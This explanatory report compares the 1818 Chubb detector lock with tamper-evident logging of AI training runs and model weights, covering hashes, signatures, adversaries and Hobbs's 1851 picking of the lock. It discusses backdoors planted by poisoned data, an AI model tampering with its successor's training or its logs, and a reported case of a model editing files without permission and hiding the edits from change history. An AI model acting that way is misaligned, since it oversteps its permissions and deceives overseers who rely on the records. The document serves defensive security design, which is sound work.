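# The Chubb detector lock as a model for tamper-evident logging of AI training runs and model weights

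## Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and the records of a training run

The Chubb detector lock, a British lock of 1818, jammed when somebody tried to pick it. The owner's own key then failed at its next use, which alerted him to the attempt. Most security devices are designed to keep people out, but a skilled enough intruder may still get in, or at least try without anyone noticing. The detector lock also dealt with this problem. It raises the question of whether a device can be built so that its owner always learns of interference, even if nobody can always prevent it.

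AI developers now face the same question about files. Training a large model produces an enormous set of numbers, called weights, and records of how the developer arrived at them. Both are stored on computers that the developer's own staff run and that intruders may reach. Several recent proposals would make the records tamper-evident, so that any alteration shows. The comparison with the lock is imperfect, mainly because an inspector may doubt the company that keeps the training log, whereas a householder gains nothing by picking his own lock.

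### Four terms for tampering

Smith's encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence* (2011) says that marketing departments like the phrase "tamper-proof", which engineers regard as an aspiration. Engineers speak instead of tamper resistance, tamper detection, tamper response and tamper evidence.

Tamper resistance makes interference difficult. Weingart (2000), in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, compares it to a bank vault and gives the example of a cash machine design that required an inch-thick case of mild steel around a second inch-thick box for the money. Thieves responded with towing chains and four-wheel-drive vehicles. An owner who relies on thick steel alone may also never find out about a break-in if the intruder works neatly and replaces whatever he cut away.

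*Tamper Detection* (Caddy, 2011) defines the term as a device's ability to sense attempted tampering while it is still in progress, for instance through switches on covers or sensors for voltage, temperature and X-rays. Tamper response is what the device does next. It can sound an alarm if guards are nearby, or erase its secrets before the intruder reaches them if it is unattended.

Tamper evidence leaves a trace that someone can find later. Weingart describes a paint containing tiny capsules of a second color, which bleeds onto the surface when the paint is scratched. Another method is to heat and quench an aluminum case until fine cracks cover it. The pattern of cracks is unique to each case, so an auditor can compare it with an earlier photograph. Neither method stops an intruder, and both are useful only if someone checks for tampering. They work well combined with tamper resistance,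 because if a case takes days to breach, a regular audit may find the marks before the intruder gets in.

Smith's definition of tamper evidence requires an irreversible physical change. This is too strict for comparing locks with logs, because the owner of a Chubb lock could reset it, and a digital log undergoes no physical change that an auditor could see with the naked eye. In a wider sense that fits both, a design is tamper-evident if interference leaves a trace that a later inspector can detect, whether or not the design stops the interference. Chubb's lock was tamper-evident in this sense and also somewhat tamper-resistant, because the catch that recorded a clumsy attempt also held the bolt shut.

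### Lock, seal and alarm

Much of the clearest writing on these distinctions comes from Roger Johnston and his colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who tested security seals by defeating them. In their usage, a lock delays and complicates entry, while an alarm, or intrusion detector, reports entry as it happens. *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia, 1996) describes a seal as a device that leaves unambiguous, non-erasable evidence that someone got in, without delaying or complicating entry. *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006), a one-page summary from the same group, lists utility meters, courier bags, voting machines and nuclear safeguards among the uses of seals.

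*The "Town Crier" Approach to Monitoring* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) explains that seals and alarms fail in different ways. A seal has to store evidence of tampering until an inspector comes, and many of the best attacks let the seal record the entry and then erase or remove that record. An alarm sends a signal at once instead of storing evidence, so an intruder has to block the signal. A log file kept on a server until an auditor reads it has the same weakness as a seal, while a log that sends each entry to another machine as it is written has some of the weakness of an alarm.

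Johnston and Garcia define "defeating" a seal as getting at the protected contents without leaving evidence that the inspection procedure for that seal can detect. A seal therefore counts as defeated even if the intruder leaves a trace that the procedure misses.

Sources use "tamper detection" in different senses. The Los Alamos presentation *New Approaches to Tamper and Intrusion Detection for Safeguards and Transport Security* uses it for discovery after the fact and "intrusion detection" for discovery in real time. Caddy uses "tamper detection" in the usual computing sense, which is close to the Los Alamos team's "intrusion detection". This report uses the computing sense from here on.

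### What a training run leaves on disk

A neural network is a very large calculation, and its weights are the numbers in it that training determines. Anyone who has all the weights, and ordinary software to run them, has the model the developer paid to make.

A training run produces the weights in a series of steps. *GoCkpt* (2025), a paper on saving the state of a run efficiently, divides a step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update. In the forward pass, the network processes a batch of data with its current weights. The backward pass computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The update then shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the next step starts from the new values.

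The update does not rely on the latest gradient alone. Adam, the most common family of update rules for language models, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  and  v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

The constants β₁ and β₂ lie just below 1, and the weight moves by an amount roughly proportional to m/√v. The averages m and v are the optimizer state. According to *LLMTailor* (2026), a run that resumes without them can show large spikes or noisy updates.

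A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights, usually with the optimizer state, at one moment of the run. Developers save checkpoints so that they do not lose the whole run if it crashes. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes a checkpoint saved at step 10,000 of a run at the Allen Institute for AI. The model has 166.7 billion weights, which fill 621 GiB at four bytes each (a GiB is about 1.07 billion bytes). Each of the optimizer's two averages takes up the same amount of space, which brings the checkpoint to 1,863 GiB. Everything else takes up about 0.04 GiB, including the step counters, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the settings and the list of data files. Without this small part of the checkpoint, nobody could work out which data the run was due to use next.

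A thief who only wants to use the model needs much less than the full checkpoint. He can leave out the optimizer state and store each weight in two bytes, which reduces the same model to about 310 GiB.

Two kinds of record accompany these files. The training transcript consists of the data, code, settings and checkpoints that a verifier could use to re-run parts of the training. The access log is a running list of which person or program opened, copied or changed a file, and when. Both records are also files, so someone with the right permissions can edit them.

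### Hashes and signatures

Comparing two copies of a 1,863 GiB checkpoint byte by byte is slow and requires having both copies. A hash avoids this. It is a short fingerprint that a fixed public procedure computes from data of any length. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits. If a single weight changes, the hash changes, and nobody can feasibly construct different data with the same hash.

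Computing one over a large model still takes time, so *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes a way of auditing how a company adapts a proprietary model, splits the work. The software cuts each array X into chunks of fixed size, hashes them all in parallel to get h₀, h₁, …, hₘ₋₁, and then hashes the joined results:

H(X) = H(h₀ ‖ h₁ ‖ … ‖ hₘ₋₁)

The sign ‖ means that one string follows another. The final value depends on every chunk and on their order, so swapping two chunks changes it, just as altering one does.

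A hash stored next to the file it describes gives little protection, since an intruder who replaces the file can replace the hash too. One remedy is to publish the hash or give it to someone else early on. The hash is then a commitment, because the developer can no longer change the data unnoticed. Another remedy is a digital signature, which the signer makes with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to produce a new one. Johnston and colleagues saw that this would be useful in arms control, because a country under inspection could check the data leaving its facility but could not forge them unless it broke the cipher, stole the key, or compromised the equipment or the people handling it.

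*AIBoMGen* (2026) combines the two in a prototype platform for training fairly simple models. During training, the platform records hashes of the dataset and the trained model in a signed file. A verifier can later upload either one, and the service recomputes its hash and compares it with the recorded hash. A match shows that the file is the one in the record, but whether the record was accurate when the platform signed it depends on who controlled the platform.

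### Five kinds of interference

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider poisoned data the main tampering danger during a training run. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a trigger phrase sets off, in models of 600 million to 13 billion weights. An attacker can poison public web data without access to the developer's systems. The poison then affects the weights through training steps that an accurate log will show as ordinary.

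With conventional software, a suspicious customer can rebuild the program from its source code and compare hashes. This check does not work for AI training. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that small differences in the order of operations on the chips add up over millions of steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines end in different weights. The hashes of an original run and a repeat would therefore differ even if the developer were honest.

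An attacker can also change the weights after training, or swap in a different model. Banerjee and Aarne worry less about crude changes, such as setting weights to zero or adding random noise, because comparing the weights with saved checkpoints reveals them. They worry more about an attacker training a poisoned model elsewhere and substituting it for the real one. They propose signing the checkpoints and checking their hashes at each stage of development. Hashes work well against a swap because the substitute's hash cannot match the signed value.

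Copying the weights, unlike altering them, leaves the file unchanged. Weingart had already pointed out that thieves can steal information without removing it from where its owner keeps it. The file's hash is the same before and after the theft, so no inspection of the file will reveal that a second copy exists. Any evidence has to come from outside the file, such as from an access log or a record of network traffic. Security specialists class unauthorized copying as a breach of confidentiality and unauthorized alteration as a breach of integrity.

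A developer might also run training that it never declares. No intruder is involved, and every entry in the log may be correct, but the log is incomplete. Nuclear inspectors have long had to deal with this problem. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has to verify both the correctness and the completeness of what states declare. A hash can help with correctness, but it cannot reveal a file that nobody submitted.

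Finally, someone can edit the record itself. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) considers a firm that can rewrite the history of how its model changed in use. Such a firm could delete the signs of drift that tend to precede trouble once they became inconvenient. People rarely edit a record for its own sake, but doing so can hide any of the other acts the log would have shown.

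### Four adversaries and their hold on the log

An outside intruder starts with no control over the log but may gain it while breaking in, since an administrator's credentials can give access to both the logging system and the model. Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely to attack a model's integrity. They leave out financially motivated criminals, who would make more money by stealing the weights or demanding a ransom.

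An insider already has legitimate access, but how much of the log he controls depends on his role. An engineer may be able to change only the entries for his own jobs. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior executives, by contrast, can often override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need.

The AI model itself may be the adversary when it works inside the developer's systems, where companies use models to write code and increasingly hope to automate research. A model with its own aims could tamper with its successor's training. It could also alter the log if its permissions allowed this or if it found a way around them. In the April 2026 system card (the published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the model found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took steps to keep the edits out of the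 change history. Anthropic put such cover-ups at under 0.001 percent of interactions and saw no clear case in the final version. It judged that the model was using forbidden means to complete an assigned task and had no hidden goal. The episode is still directly relevant to logging because the model interfered with both a file and its record in one operation.

For a regulator, the developer is the hardest case because it controls the log from the first entry, along with the computers, the signing keys and the people who could explain a discrepancy. Johnston and Maerli make the same distinction in nuclear security. In domestic safeguards, a state protects its own material against thieves and disloyal staff, and its fences and guards help it do so. In treaty inspection, the state itself is the suspect. It has a nation's resources, and the same fences and guards may help it cheat. Both systems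 have to operate at the same time in the same building. Johnston and Maerli criticize the habit of taking seals and methods developed for domestic safeguards and using them almost unchanged for treaty inspection. A company that offers a regulator the log it built to catch intruders would be doing much the same.

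## The built-in detector: how Chubb's lock recorded an attempt

Jeremiah Chubb's customers had the easier problem, because they suspected only outsiders. In 1817 burglars got into the naval dockyard at Portsmouth, on England's south coast. *Chubb Detector Lock*, a short history, reports that they used counterfeit keys, while *A brief history of the Chubb Detector lock*, an article for locksmiths and collectors, mentions common lock-picking tools. The government offered a reward for a lock that only its own key could open. Chubb, who ran a ships' ironmongery in nearby Portsea with his brother Charles, patented his detector lock on 3 February 1818. He won 100 guineas (£105), according to the Chubb Archive, which the History of Locks Museum maintains.

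Other inventors were already trying to catch people who used false keys. In 1815 Mitchell and Lawton patented a lock in which a turning key threw out movable pieces behind it, so nobody could turn it back or withdraw it. A wrong key stayed stuck until the owner destroyed the lock. Thomas Ruxton's patent of May 1816 covered several less drastic detectors, which showed the owner, when he next used the true key, that someone had lifted a part of the lock too high. Ruxton also offered a version that trapped the key, because he thought a frightening result would deter tampering.

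Chubb's principle was therefore not new. Encyclopaedia Britannica's *Lock* (1860) calls Ruxton's lock "exactly the same in principle". It attributes Chubb's greater fame to better workmanship, more moving parts than usual and the lucky choice of the name "Detector", which appealed to the public.

### How a lever lock works

In a lever lock, a square stud called the stump sticks out from the side of the bolt. A stack of flat metal plates, called levers or, by older writers, tumblers, lies next to the bolt. The levers pivot on one pin at one end, and a spring presses each of them down. Each lever has a lengthwise slot, or gate, wide enough for the stump, but the gates are at different heights. The bolt can move only when someone raises every lever by the right amount, which lets the stump slide along the gates.

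The key does this with a row of steps. Each step lifts one lever, and a last step pushes the bolt. If lever i needs a lift of hᵢ and the key gives it xᵢ, the bolt moves only when

|xᵢ − hᵢ| ≤ t for every lever i,

where t is the small clearance between the stump and the gate.

In earlier locks, the levers only had to rise high enough to clear the bolt, so a thief could hold a lever up with one pick and move the bolt with another. Robert Barron's lock of 1778 made a lever block the bolt when it was too high as well as when it was too low. Chubb built on Barron's design because lifting a lever too high is a useful warning only if the true key never does it.

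The detector catches when any lever is lifted too far (xᵢ − hᵢ > d, where d is somewhat larger than t). A lever that rises too little also blocks the bolt but leaves no trace.

### One attempt, from the false key to the reset

*On the Construction of Locks and Keys* (1850), John Chubb's paper for the Institution of Civil Engineers, describes the version of the detector lock that he and Ebenezer Hunter patented in 1847. It has six levers. The bottom lever carries a tooth, which sits close to a catch called the detector spring, and a pin, which rises if any lever goes too high.

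Suppose an intruder tries a false key whose fourth step is slightly too long. As he turns it, the fourth lever rises past its proper height and lifts the pin and the bottom lever with it. The detector spring then hooks the bottom lever. When the intruder takes his key out, the other levers drop back but the bottom lever stays up with its gate out of line, so the bolt is stuck even if somebody raises all the other levers correctly. Nothing looks different from outside the door, and according to Encyclopaedia Britannica, the intruder may leave without knowing he has left a trace.

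Later the owner turns his own key. It should open the lock at once, but the stump runs into the bottom lever and the key sticks. He now knows that something has lifted a lever too high.

To free the lock, he turns the key the other way, as though locking a door that is already locked. The bolt moves forward a short distance, and a sloping edge on it raises the detector spring, so the bottom lever falls back into place. The key then opens the lock normally. Chubb Archive's *The Chubb Detector*, which reproduces the company's 1930 catalogue, calls this regulating the lock and explains that the bolt can make this short movement only when the proper key has lifted the levers correctly. An ordinary false key therefore cannot remove the evidence it has created.

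The lock records an attempt as it happens, but the owner doesn't find out until he next uses the lock. If he visits his strongroom only on Fridays, an attempt on Monday night goes unnoticed until Friday. The detector resembles a seal in this respect, except that the owner cannot open his own door without discovering the evidence. Software that loaded a checkpoint only after matching its hash against a signed value would have the same advantage, because engineers would discover an altered file during ordinary work, without scheduling an audit.

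A jammed lock shows only that at least one lever went too high at some time since the last successful use. It doesn't show when this happened, how many attempts there were or who made them. Regulating the lock clears the jam and so erases this evidence. If two partners hold keys to the same strongroom, the first to arrive may find and clear the jam without the other ever learning of it. An access log can record far more detail and can keep the entry after someone has dealt with the problem.

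### Four patents

Each of the company's principal patents before the Great Exhibition of 1851 changed either the detector's catch or the way of releasing it.

| Patent | Patentees | Detector | How the owner regulated the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1818 | Jeremiah Chubb | Rocking arm | Turned a separate regulating key as if to unlock |
| 1824 | Charles Chubb | Rocking arm | Turned the ordinary key as if to lock again |
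| 1833 | Charles Chubb and Ebenezer Hunter | Hook on the end of a lever | Turned the ordinary key as if to lock again |
| 1847 | John Chubb and Ebenezer Hunter | Spring that catches the bottom lever | Turned the ordinary key as if to lock again |

In the early form that Encyclopaedia Britannica illustrates, the detector is a small arm that pivots on a pin in its middle. One end reaches over all the levers and the other rests against a spring. The arm returns after a slight push, but a lever that rises too far pushes it past its tipping point. The spring then drives it the rest of the way, and a tooth on the arm falls into a notch in the bolt and holds the bolt in place.

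A surviving lock from the spring of 1820 shows how the separate regulating key worked. Chubb Archive's *Lock Number 696* describes a second, smaller brass bolt inside the case, with its own stud. The regulating key raised each lever to the height where its narrow slot lined up with that stud. The small bolt could then slide across and cancel the detector.

The same lock also shows that a detector can fail without anyone noticing. It turned up in 2009 in a desk in Albuquerque, New Mexico, whose owner reported that the lock and key worked. Photographs of the inside showed that the detector spring had broken and its end was lying at the bottom of the case. In normal use, a lock with a broken detector opens just as smoothly as one that nobody has tampered with. The only way to tell them apart without opening the case is to trip the detector on purpose, and the retired Chubb locksmith who restored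 the lock made an extra key for this. An auditor can test a log similarly by making a change that should appear in it and checking that it does.

*Chubbs improved patent rimlock*, a description of a lock from about 1827, says that owners soon found it inconvenient to keep a second key for regulating the lock. Chubb experimented with a remedy before he patented one. In a lock from April 1821, illustrated in Chubb Archive's *Site Background*, the owner released the detector by turning his ordinary key a quarter of the way, pulling it outward slightly and turning it further. The 1824 patent added a second set of gates to the levers, which made this easier because the ordinary key could now regulate the lock with a reverse turn.

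The 1833 patent dealt with a problem that the detector had created. Pushing the rocking arm past its spring took noticeable force, so a skilled picker who felt a lever suddenly become heavier could conclude that it was just above the correct height and ease it back down. *A brief history of the Chubb Detector lock* explains that the new hook needed much less force to trip, which gave the picker less to feel, and was cheaper to make. However, the hook was easier to reach. *Chubb new patent iron door lock circa 1836* notes that smaller locks of this type often have steel guard plates to stop anyone from pushing the hook aside with a wire and releasing the detector without a key.

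By 1847 the company had moved the detector again and given all the levers the same shape along the lower edge, where the key touches them. In earlier locks these edges varied, so an intruder who took an impression of them could learn something about the key.

### Who can clear the evidence

The 1824 change made the lock more convenient but somewhat less secure. With the 1818 lock, a servant who secretly copied the everyday key could open the door, but if he had tripped the detector while perfecting his copy, he could not clear it without the regulating key, which the owner could keep somewhere else. From 1824, a good copy of the everyday key both opened the lock and cleared the detector. John Chubb's remark that nothing but the lock's "own key" could restore it is true only if an exact copy counts as the same key.

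According to *A brief history of the Chubb Detector lock*, some later prison locks kept the older arrangement of a separate regulating key so that the governor or a senior officer would learn of any tampering. Only the governor's key could reset the detector, so a warder who found a lock jammed had to fetch the governor, even if the warder had caused the jam himself or taken a bribe from the prisoner who did.

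This arrangement suits an organization that has doubts about its own staff. An AI developer could copy it by letting engineers see an alert about the weights but not dismiss it. It doesn't protect against a dishonest governor, who could reset the lock and tell nobody. A regulator who suspects the developer's management faces the same problem, and would want the resetting key, or its digital equivalent, to be held outside the company.

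### False alarms and lock-outs

A jam does not prove that anyone attempted a burglary. The 1930 catalogue in Chubb Archive's *The Chubb Detector* warns that accidentally using a wrong key may have the same effect. The lock responds to the height of a lever, and a clerk with the wrong key can raise it as high as a thief can.

How much this weakens the evidence depends on how often innocent jams and burglars' attempts each happen. If somebody in an office jams the lock with the wrong key once a month and a burglar tries it once in ten years, the owner will see about 120 innocent jams for every criminal one. He will probably be resetting the lock out of habit long before the burglar comes, unless he asks his staff each time whether one of them made a mistake.

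The true key should cause no false alarms. In the discussion of John Chubb's paper, the engineer John Farey said that the true key could never lift a lever too high. That holds only as long as the key and the levers keep their shape. Another speaker, Owen, reported that a steam engine at Portsmouth dockyard had locked and unlocked one of the locks more than 460,000 times, and that a gauge showed no appreciable wear on the levers or the key afterwards. This is good evidence that ordinary use would not gradually spoil the fit. The test did not show how durable the detector was, because the true key does not trip it.

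The detector also let anyone who could reach a lever through the keyhole jam the lock to annoy the owner, even if they could not open it. With the 1818 lock, an owner who had left his regulating key at home could not then get in, and prison staff might have to wait for the governor before they could open a door urgently. After 1824, the owner needed only one extra turn of the ordinary key.

The way the later locks reset could cause a worse lock-out. Regulating the lock requires the bolt to move slightly beyond its locked position. If the hole in the door frame is too shallow or its end is filled with dirt, the bolt cannot move far enough, so the sloping edge never raises the detector spring and the bottom lever stays caught. The owner can then neither regulate the lock nor open it, even though he has the right key and knows the procedure. A log that halts a training run whenever an entry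 fails a check carries a similar risk, because a broken recorder can stop legitimate work.

### The convict's trial

The best-known early test of the lock involved a prisoner on one of the hulks, the old ships used as jails at Portsmouth. Owen told the story in the discussion of John Chubb's paper. The prisoner, a lockmaker with a reputation for picking locks, said that he had easily picked one of the best locks by Joseph Bramah, Chubb's chief rival, and that he could pick Chubb's too.

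The dockyard's commissioner and some of its principal officers put their seals on a Chubb lock and gave it to him. He also received files, blank keys, any tools he asked for and a second lock built on the same principle to study freely. If he succeeded, Chubb would pay him £100 and he would receive a free pardon. He worked for two or three months, repeatedly lifting levers too high, and then gave up. He said that no man could pick these locks or open them with false instruments.

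Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, a history of Victorian lock-picking contests, dates the trial to 1824 and says it lasted several weeks. Owen spoke about 25 years later, at a meeting where the manufacturer was presenting his own product, so his account may be exaggerated. Churchill also notes that Charles Chubb used the result to his advantage.

Even so, the trial is fairly good evidence that the lock was hard to pick. The man had skill, time, tools, a sample lock to practice on and a very strong motive. Few burglars would have had as much. His failure shows that one capable craftsman could not pick the lock with the methods of the 1820s. Picking it was still possible, as the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs proved in 1851.

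The story is less clear about the detector. Owen said that each time the convict tripped it, the lock was "undetected, or re-adjusted, for his subsequent trials". Chubb called a lock "detected" when its detector had caught, so "undetected" here means reset. Owen did not say who reset it. If an officer did it with the proper key, the convict had an advantage over a burglar, who could not move the bolt after tripping the detector until the owner came. The lock would then have withstood a harder test than it would meet in use. If the convict reset it himself with his files and blanks, he had found a way to erase the evidence of his own attempts, and the lock had failed as a detector even though it kept him out.

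An officer seems more likely to have reset the lock, because a man who could reset it with a homemade key would have been close to opening it. The repeated jams show that an expert who knew about the detector, and had a similar lock to study, still could not avoid setting it off.

### Farey's argument about repeated attempts

In the discussion of John Chubb's paper, Farey gave the clearest explanation of why a record of failures might make a lock safer. He was criticizing Bramah's lock, which had no detector. Anyone who briefly got hold of a Bramah key could take an impression and make a copy, and a notched turkey quill had been enough to open one of the locks. Because a failed attempt with a bad copy left no trace, Farey said, "the impunity was an encouragement to repeat the attempt" until one succeeded.

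He then described the same thief's attempt on a Chubb lock. A maker of false keys usually leaves the steps too long and files them down, trying the key in the lock as he goes. With six levers, he cannot tell from a failure which step is wrong, so he is as likely to spoil a good step as to correct a bad one. A detector ends this process at the first trial if even one step is too long. Starting with short steps avoids triggering the detector, but adding metal to a key is much harder than removing it.

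A little algebra shows how much the detector could matter. Let p be the chance that any one attempt opens the lock and c the chance that a failed attempt trips the detector. Assume that the attempts are independent and that the intruder's campaign ends when the detector catches. Each attempt then opens the lock with probability p, leaves a trace with probability (1 − p)c, or fails silently, in which case he tries again. His chance P of getting in before he leaves a trace satisfies

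P = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)P,

which gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)c).

Without a detector (c = 0), a patient intruder eventually gets in (P = 1), however small the chance p that any one attempt succeeds. Farey made this complaint about Bramah's lock. If p is 1 percent and half of all failures trip the detector, P falls to about 2 percent, even though no single attempt is harder.

The detector may deter a thief who has heard of it, but it also hinders one who hasn't, because the bolt no longer moves after his first mistake. A lock that recorded the failure but kept working would lose this second effect, unless the owner read the record before the next attempt. Many computer logs likewise record a failure without preventing another attempt.

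The formula also shows that Farey's argument is weakest when c is low. He was thinking of thieves with badly cut keys, for whom c would be high. If only 2 percent of a light-handed intruder's failures trip the detector, and p is still 1 percent, P rises to about one in three. Real pickers also learn from each attempt, which the calculation ignores. According to John Chubb's printed record, Owen told the meeting that any precaution beyond the detector would add expense "without any commensurate advantage". He assumed that nobody could work on the levers without eventually lifting one too high.

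## Coverage: the openings the detector did not register

In July 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith, disproved Owen's assumption by opening a Chubb lock with a method in which the picker never needs to lift a lever too high.

He exploited a weakness in the detector's coverage, the share of the ways in that set it off. Chubb's detector responded to over-lifting, which often accompanies a break-in, but it could not register the entry itself. If a thief raised every lever correctly, the bolt moved just as it did for the owner. Hebert's *The Engineer's And Mechanic's Encyclopaedia* quotes the seventeenth-century Earl of Glamorgan, who claimed to have designed a keyhole cover that showed how many times anyone had opened the lock since the owner's last visit. Hebert thought the earl a boaster, but a working counter would have registered entries made with picks, copied keys or stolen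 keys.

Chubb's lock could register only failed attempts to open it. Once tripped, the detector held the bolt shut, so anyone who got the lock open did so without the detector being tripped at the time. Many companies have a similar gap in their computer security, because their systems raise an alert after several wrong passwords but not when a thief logs in with a stolen one.

Simply counting the possible methods is a poor way to measure coverage, because intruders use some far more than others. Let wⱼ be the share of attempts that use method j, and dⱼ the chance that this method trips the detector before the door opens. Then

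coverage = Σ wⱼdⱼ.

If nine burglars in ten use badly cut keys that always trip the detector, and the tenth uses a method that never does, coverage is 90 percent. If the other nine learn that method and switch to it, coverage falls to zero. Against a well-informed intruder, the relevant figure is therefore the lowest dⱼ among the methods he can use.

### Great George Street, 22 July 1851

Hobbs had come to London to show locks by the New York firm Day & Newell at the Great Exhibition. He told a party of scientific men there that all English locks were easy to pick, and he picked a Chubb detector lock in front of them within a few minutes. People who had not been present questioned whether the test was fair. On 21 July he wrote to the Chubb company that he would try to pick another of its locks the next day, on a strong-room door in Westminster. He invited the firm to watch, but it sent nobody.

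Eleven witnesses signed a letter describing how Hobbs opened the lock on a strong room at 34 Great George Street. Tomlinson (1853), in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, and Kastner (2006), in *National Insecurity*, both print the letter. The room was built for valuable papers and had formerly served a railway company's agents. Its lock had six levers and threw three bolts. Hobbs began at 11:35 in the morning and opened it within 25 minutes. At the witnesses' request, he then locked it again with his instruments in seven minutes, and they found no damage to the lock or the door. A Mr. Bell, who had given permission for the trial, assured them that Hobbs had never had access to the keys and had examined only the keyhole.

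Popular accounts often mistake the seven minutes Hobbs spent relocking the door for a second picking. Mental Floss' *The Man Who Picked Victorian London's Unpickable Lock* makes this mistake, and Today I Found Out's *Hobbs and His Lock Picks* describes Hobbs relocking the door and then opening it again in seven minutes. The confusion is understandable because the levers of a Chubb lock drop back after every movement of the bolt, so Hobbs had to raise all six again to lock it. For a strong-room owner, the relocking was worse than a second opening would have been, because a burglar who cannot relock the door leaves it unlocked for the owner to find. Hobbs had shown that a burglar could remove that sign too in seven more minutes.

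The witnesses' letter does not mention the detector. Tomlinson reports that the lock had one and that Hobbs did not disturb it, in which case the owner's key would have turned normally the next morning. Tomlinson's book is not a neutral source, since he edited it from Hobbs's own writings, and Churchill quotes a reviewer who called it "open to the charge of being a partisan work". One of the witnesses, Paul Hodge, had also presented Hobbs's method to a meeting of engineers three weeks earlier. But even if Hobbs did trip the detector during those 25 minutes, the owner would have found nothing, because Hobbs must have released it before the bolt could move.

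The Chubb company disputed the result for decades and was still writing to the press about it in 1890. According to Churchill, it was doubtful partly because Hobbs might have handled the lock beforehand. The objection is reasonable, since someone who has opened the case can measure the levers, and the only evidence against it was Bell's word. But Hobbs could repeat the feat. In *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, the safe-maker George Price reports watching him pick an improved patent lock on the same principle in a few minutes.

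The Westminster lock was about five years old and of the 1833 type. *A brief history of the Chubb Detector lock* says the 1847 version would certainly have been no harder for Hobbs to pick.

### How Hobbs avoided over-lifting

Hobbs found a way to tell whether a lever was too high or too low by pulling on the bolt while he moved the levers. Chubb had told the engineers in 1850 that there was "no means of telling" this.

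Tomlinson describes Hobbs's tool as two tubes, one sliding over the other. The inner tube fitted over the pin in the keyhole and had only the last step of a key, the one that moves the bolt. A weight hanging from an arm on its outer end kept up a constant pull. The outer tube had a single step, which Hobbs could slide in and out to lift any one lever.

The weight pulls the stump on the bolt against the edges of the six levers. Because no lockmaker can make the levers exactly alike, one always stands out slightly and takes most of the pressure, so it feels stiff when the picker touches it. He lifts it gently until its gate reaches the stump and the lever suddenly moves freely. The bolt then shifts slightly and presses on another lever. Friction holds the first in place while he frees the next. When he frees the last one, the weight pulls the bolt back and the lock opens.

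Each lever starts at the bottom, so the picker approaches the correct height from below. He stops when lever i's lift xᵢ reaches about hᵢ − t, where the stump first fits the gate. The detector trips only if the lift exceeds hᵢ + d, and he has no reason to raise the lever that far. In Farey's calculation, replacing a man with a badly filed key by Hobbs therefore lowers the chance c that a failure trips the detector almost to zero and raises the chance P of getting in unrecorded almost to one.

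The same method works despite the large numbers of combinations that lockmakers liked to advertise. A lock with six levers, each needing one of 20 possible lifts, has 20⁶, or 64 million, combinations. A picker who can find the right lift for one lever at a time has to try at most 6 × 20 = 120 lifts.

English experts had enough information to foresee this. An earlier edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica had described picking by feel almost thirty years before the 1860 edition. Farey also described it in the 1850 discussion, when he observed that a part of Bramah's lock under pressure would feel stiffer than the others, but he thought Bramah's workmanship was too accurate for this to help a thief. When Farey and Owen praised the detector, they overestimated its coverage because they left out this method, which Farey had dismissed as impractical.

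### Other silent ways in

A picker could also work in the opposite direction, using the gates provided for the owner's convenience in regulating the lock. Encyclopaedia Britannica points out that he could press the bolt forward into these gates and feel for the levers' heights, and that the detector did not stop him even if he had already tripped it by accident. He could then cut a key to the measurements.

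Another method, which Encyclopaedia Britannica calls established in America, let a thief copy the owner's key without taking it. The thief blackened the lower edges of the levers with smoke through the keyhole and waited for the owner to use the lock. Each step of the key wiped off some of the black as it raised its lever. The thief then came back, shone a strong light into the keyhole and used a narrow mirror to read the lengths of the steps from the marks. He needed a fairly large keyhole, but he did not have to move a lever until he had made his key.

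The detector may have missed many openings even before Hobbs. In 1832 Thomas Hart said that he had picked 18 Chubb locks, many of them in front of witnesses, but he failed to open the one the company gave him in a public contest at Wolverhampton. *A brief history of the Chubb Detector lock* concludes from accounts of his equipment that he had opened the earlier locks by taking impressions of the levers, whose edges varied in shape. It also concludes that he failed in the contest because that lock had an added ward, a fixed obstruction to the key. If so, the company won because of a part that its ordinary locks lacked, and the contest showed little about the detector.

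Burglars could also use force. Churchill quotes a journalist who thought housebreakers could open a Chubb with a jemmy, a short crowbar, as easily as any common lock. The detector did not register this either, but a splintered door frame is evidence enough, so this gap matters less than those where the intruder leaves no other sign.

### The detector as a "director"

An older objection was that the detector might help a thief by becoming a "director". Tomlinson quotes this objection from the article on locks in Hebert's encyclopaedia, published about fifteen years earlier. In the locks of Barron and Bramah, a picker could not know whether he had lifted a part too high. In Chubb's, the article suggested, he could first jam the detector in place with a carefully measured thrust from outside the door. The detector would then limit how far the levers could rise, and he could work out their range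 from it.

Tomlinson replied that the detector was meant to show that somebody had tried to pick the lock, not to prevent picking. He conceded that if it did guide the picker, that was a serious disadvantage for the owner.

The reply is weaker than it looks, because a picker who can tell how high to lift is more likely to get in and less likely to trip the detector by lifting too high. If the objection is right, the device works badly even for the purpose Tomlinson gives it. An alarm for large downloads of model weights has the same weakness if an intruder can discover its threshold and copy the file in smaller pieces.

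It is doubtful that anyone ever used the detector in the way described in Hebert's article. The thrust would have to be accurate, and Hobbs had an easier method that did not involve the detector. The objection is more convincing against a plan, also discussed by Tomlinson, to fit a detector spring to every lever. The springs would hold a lever that was too high, but they would also hold one that was just high enough, which would have made the lock easier to pick because the picker would not have to keep the lever in place.

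Encyclopaedia Britannica describes another fault in the later design that the rocking-arm lock did not share. The detector held up the back lever, so a picker could feel that the lever had not fallen and would know at once that he had left a trace.

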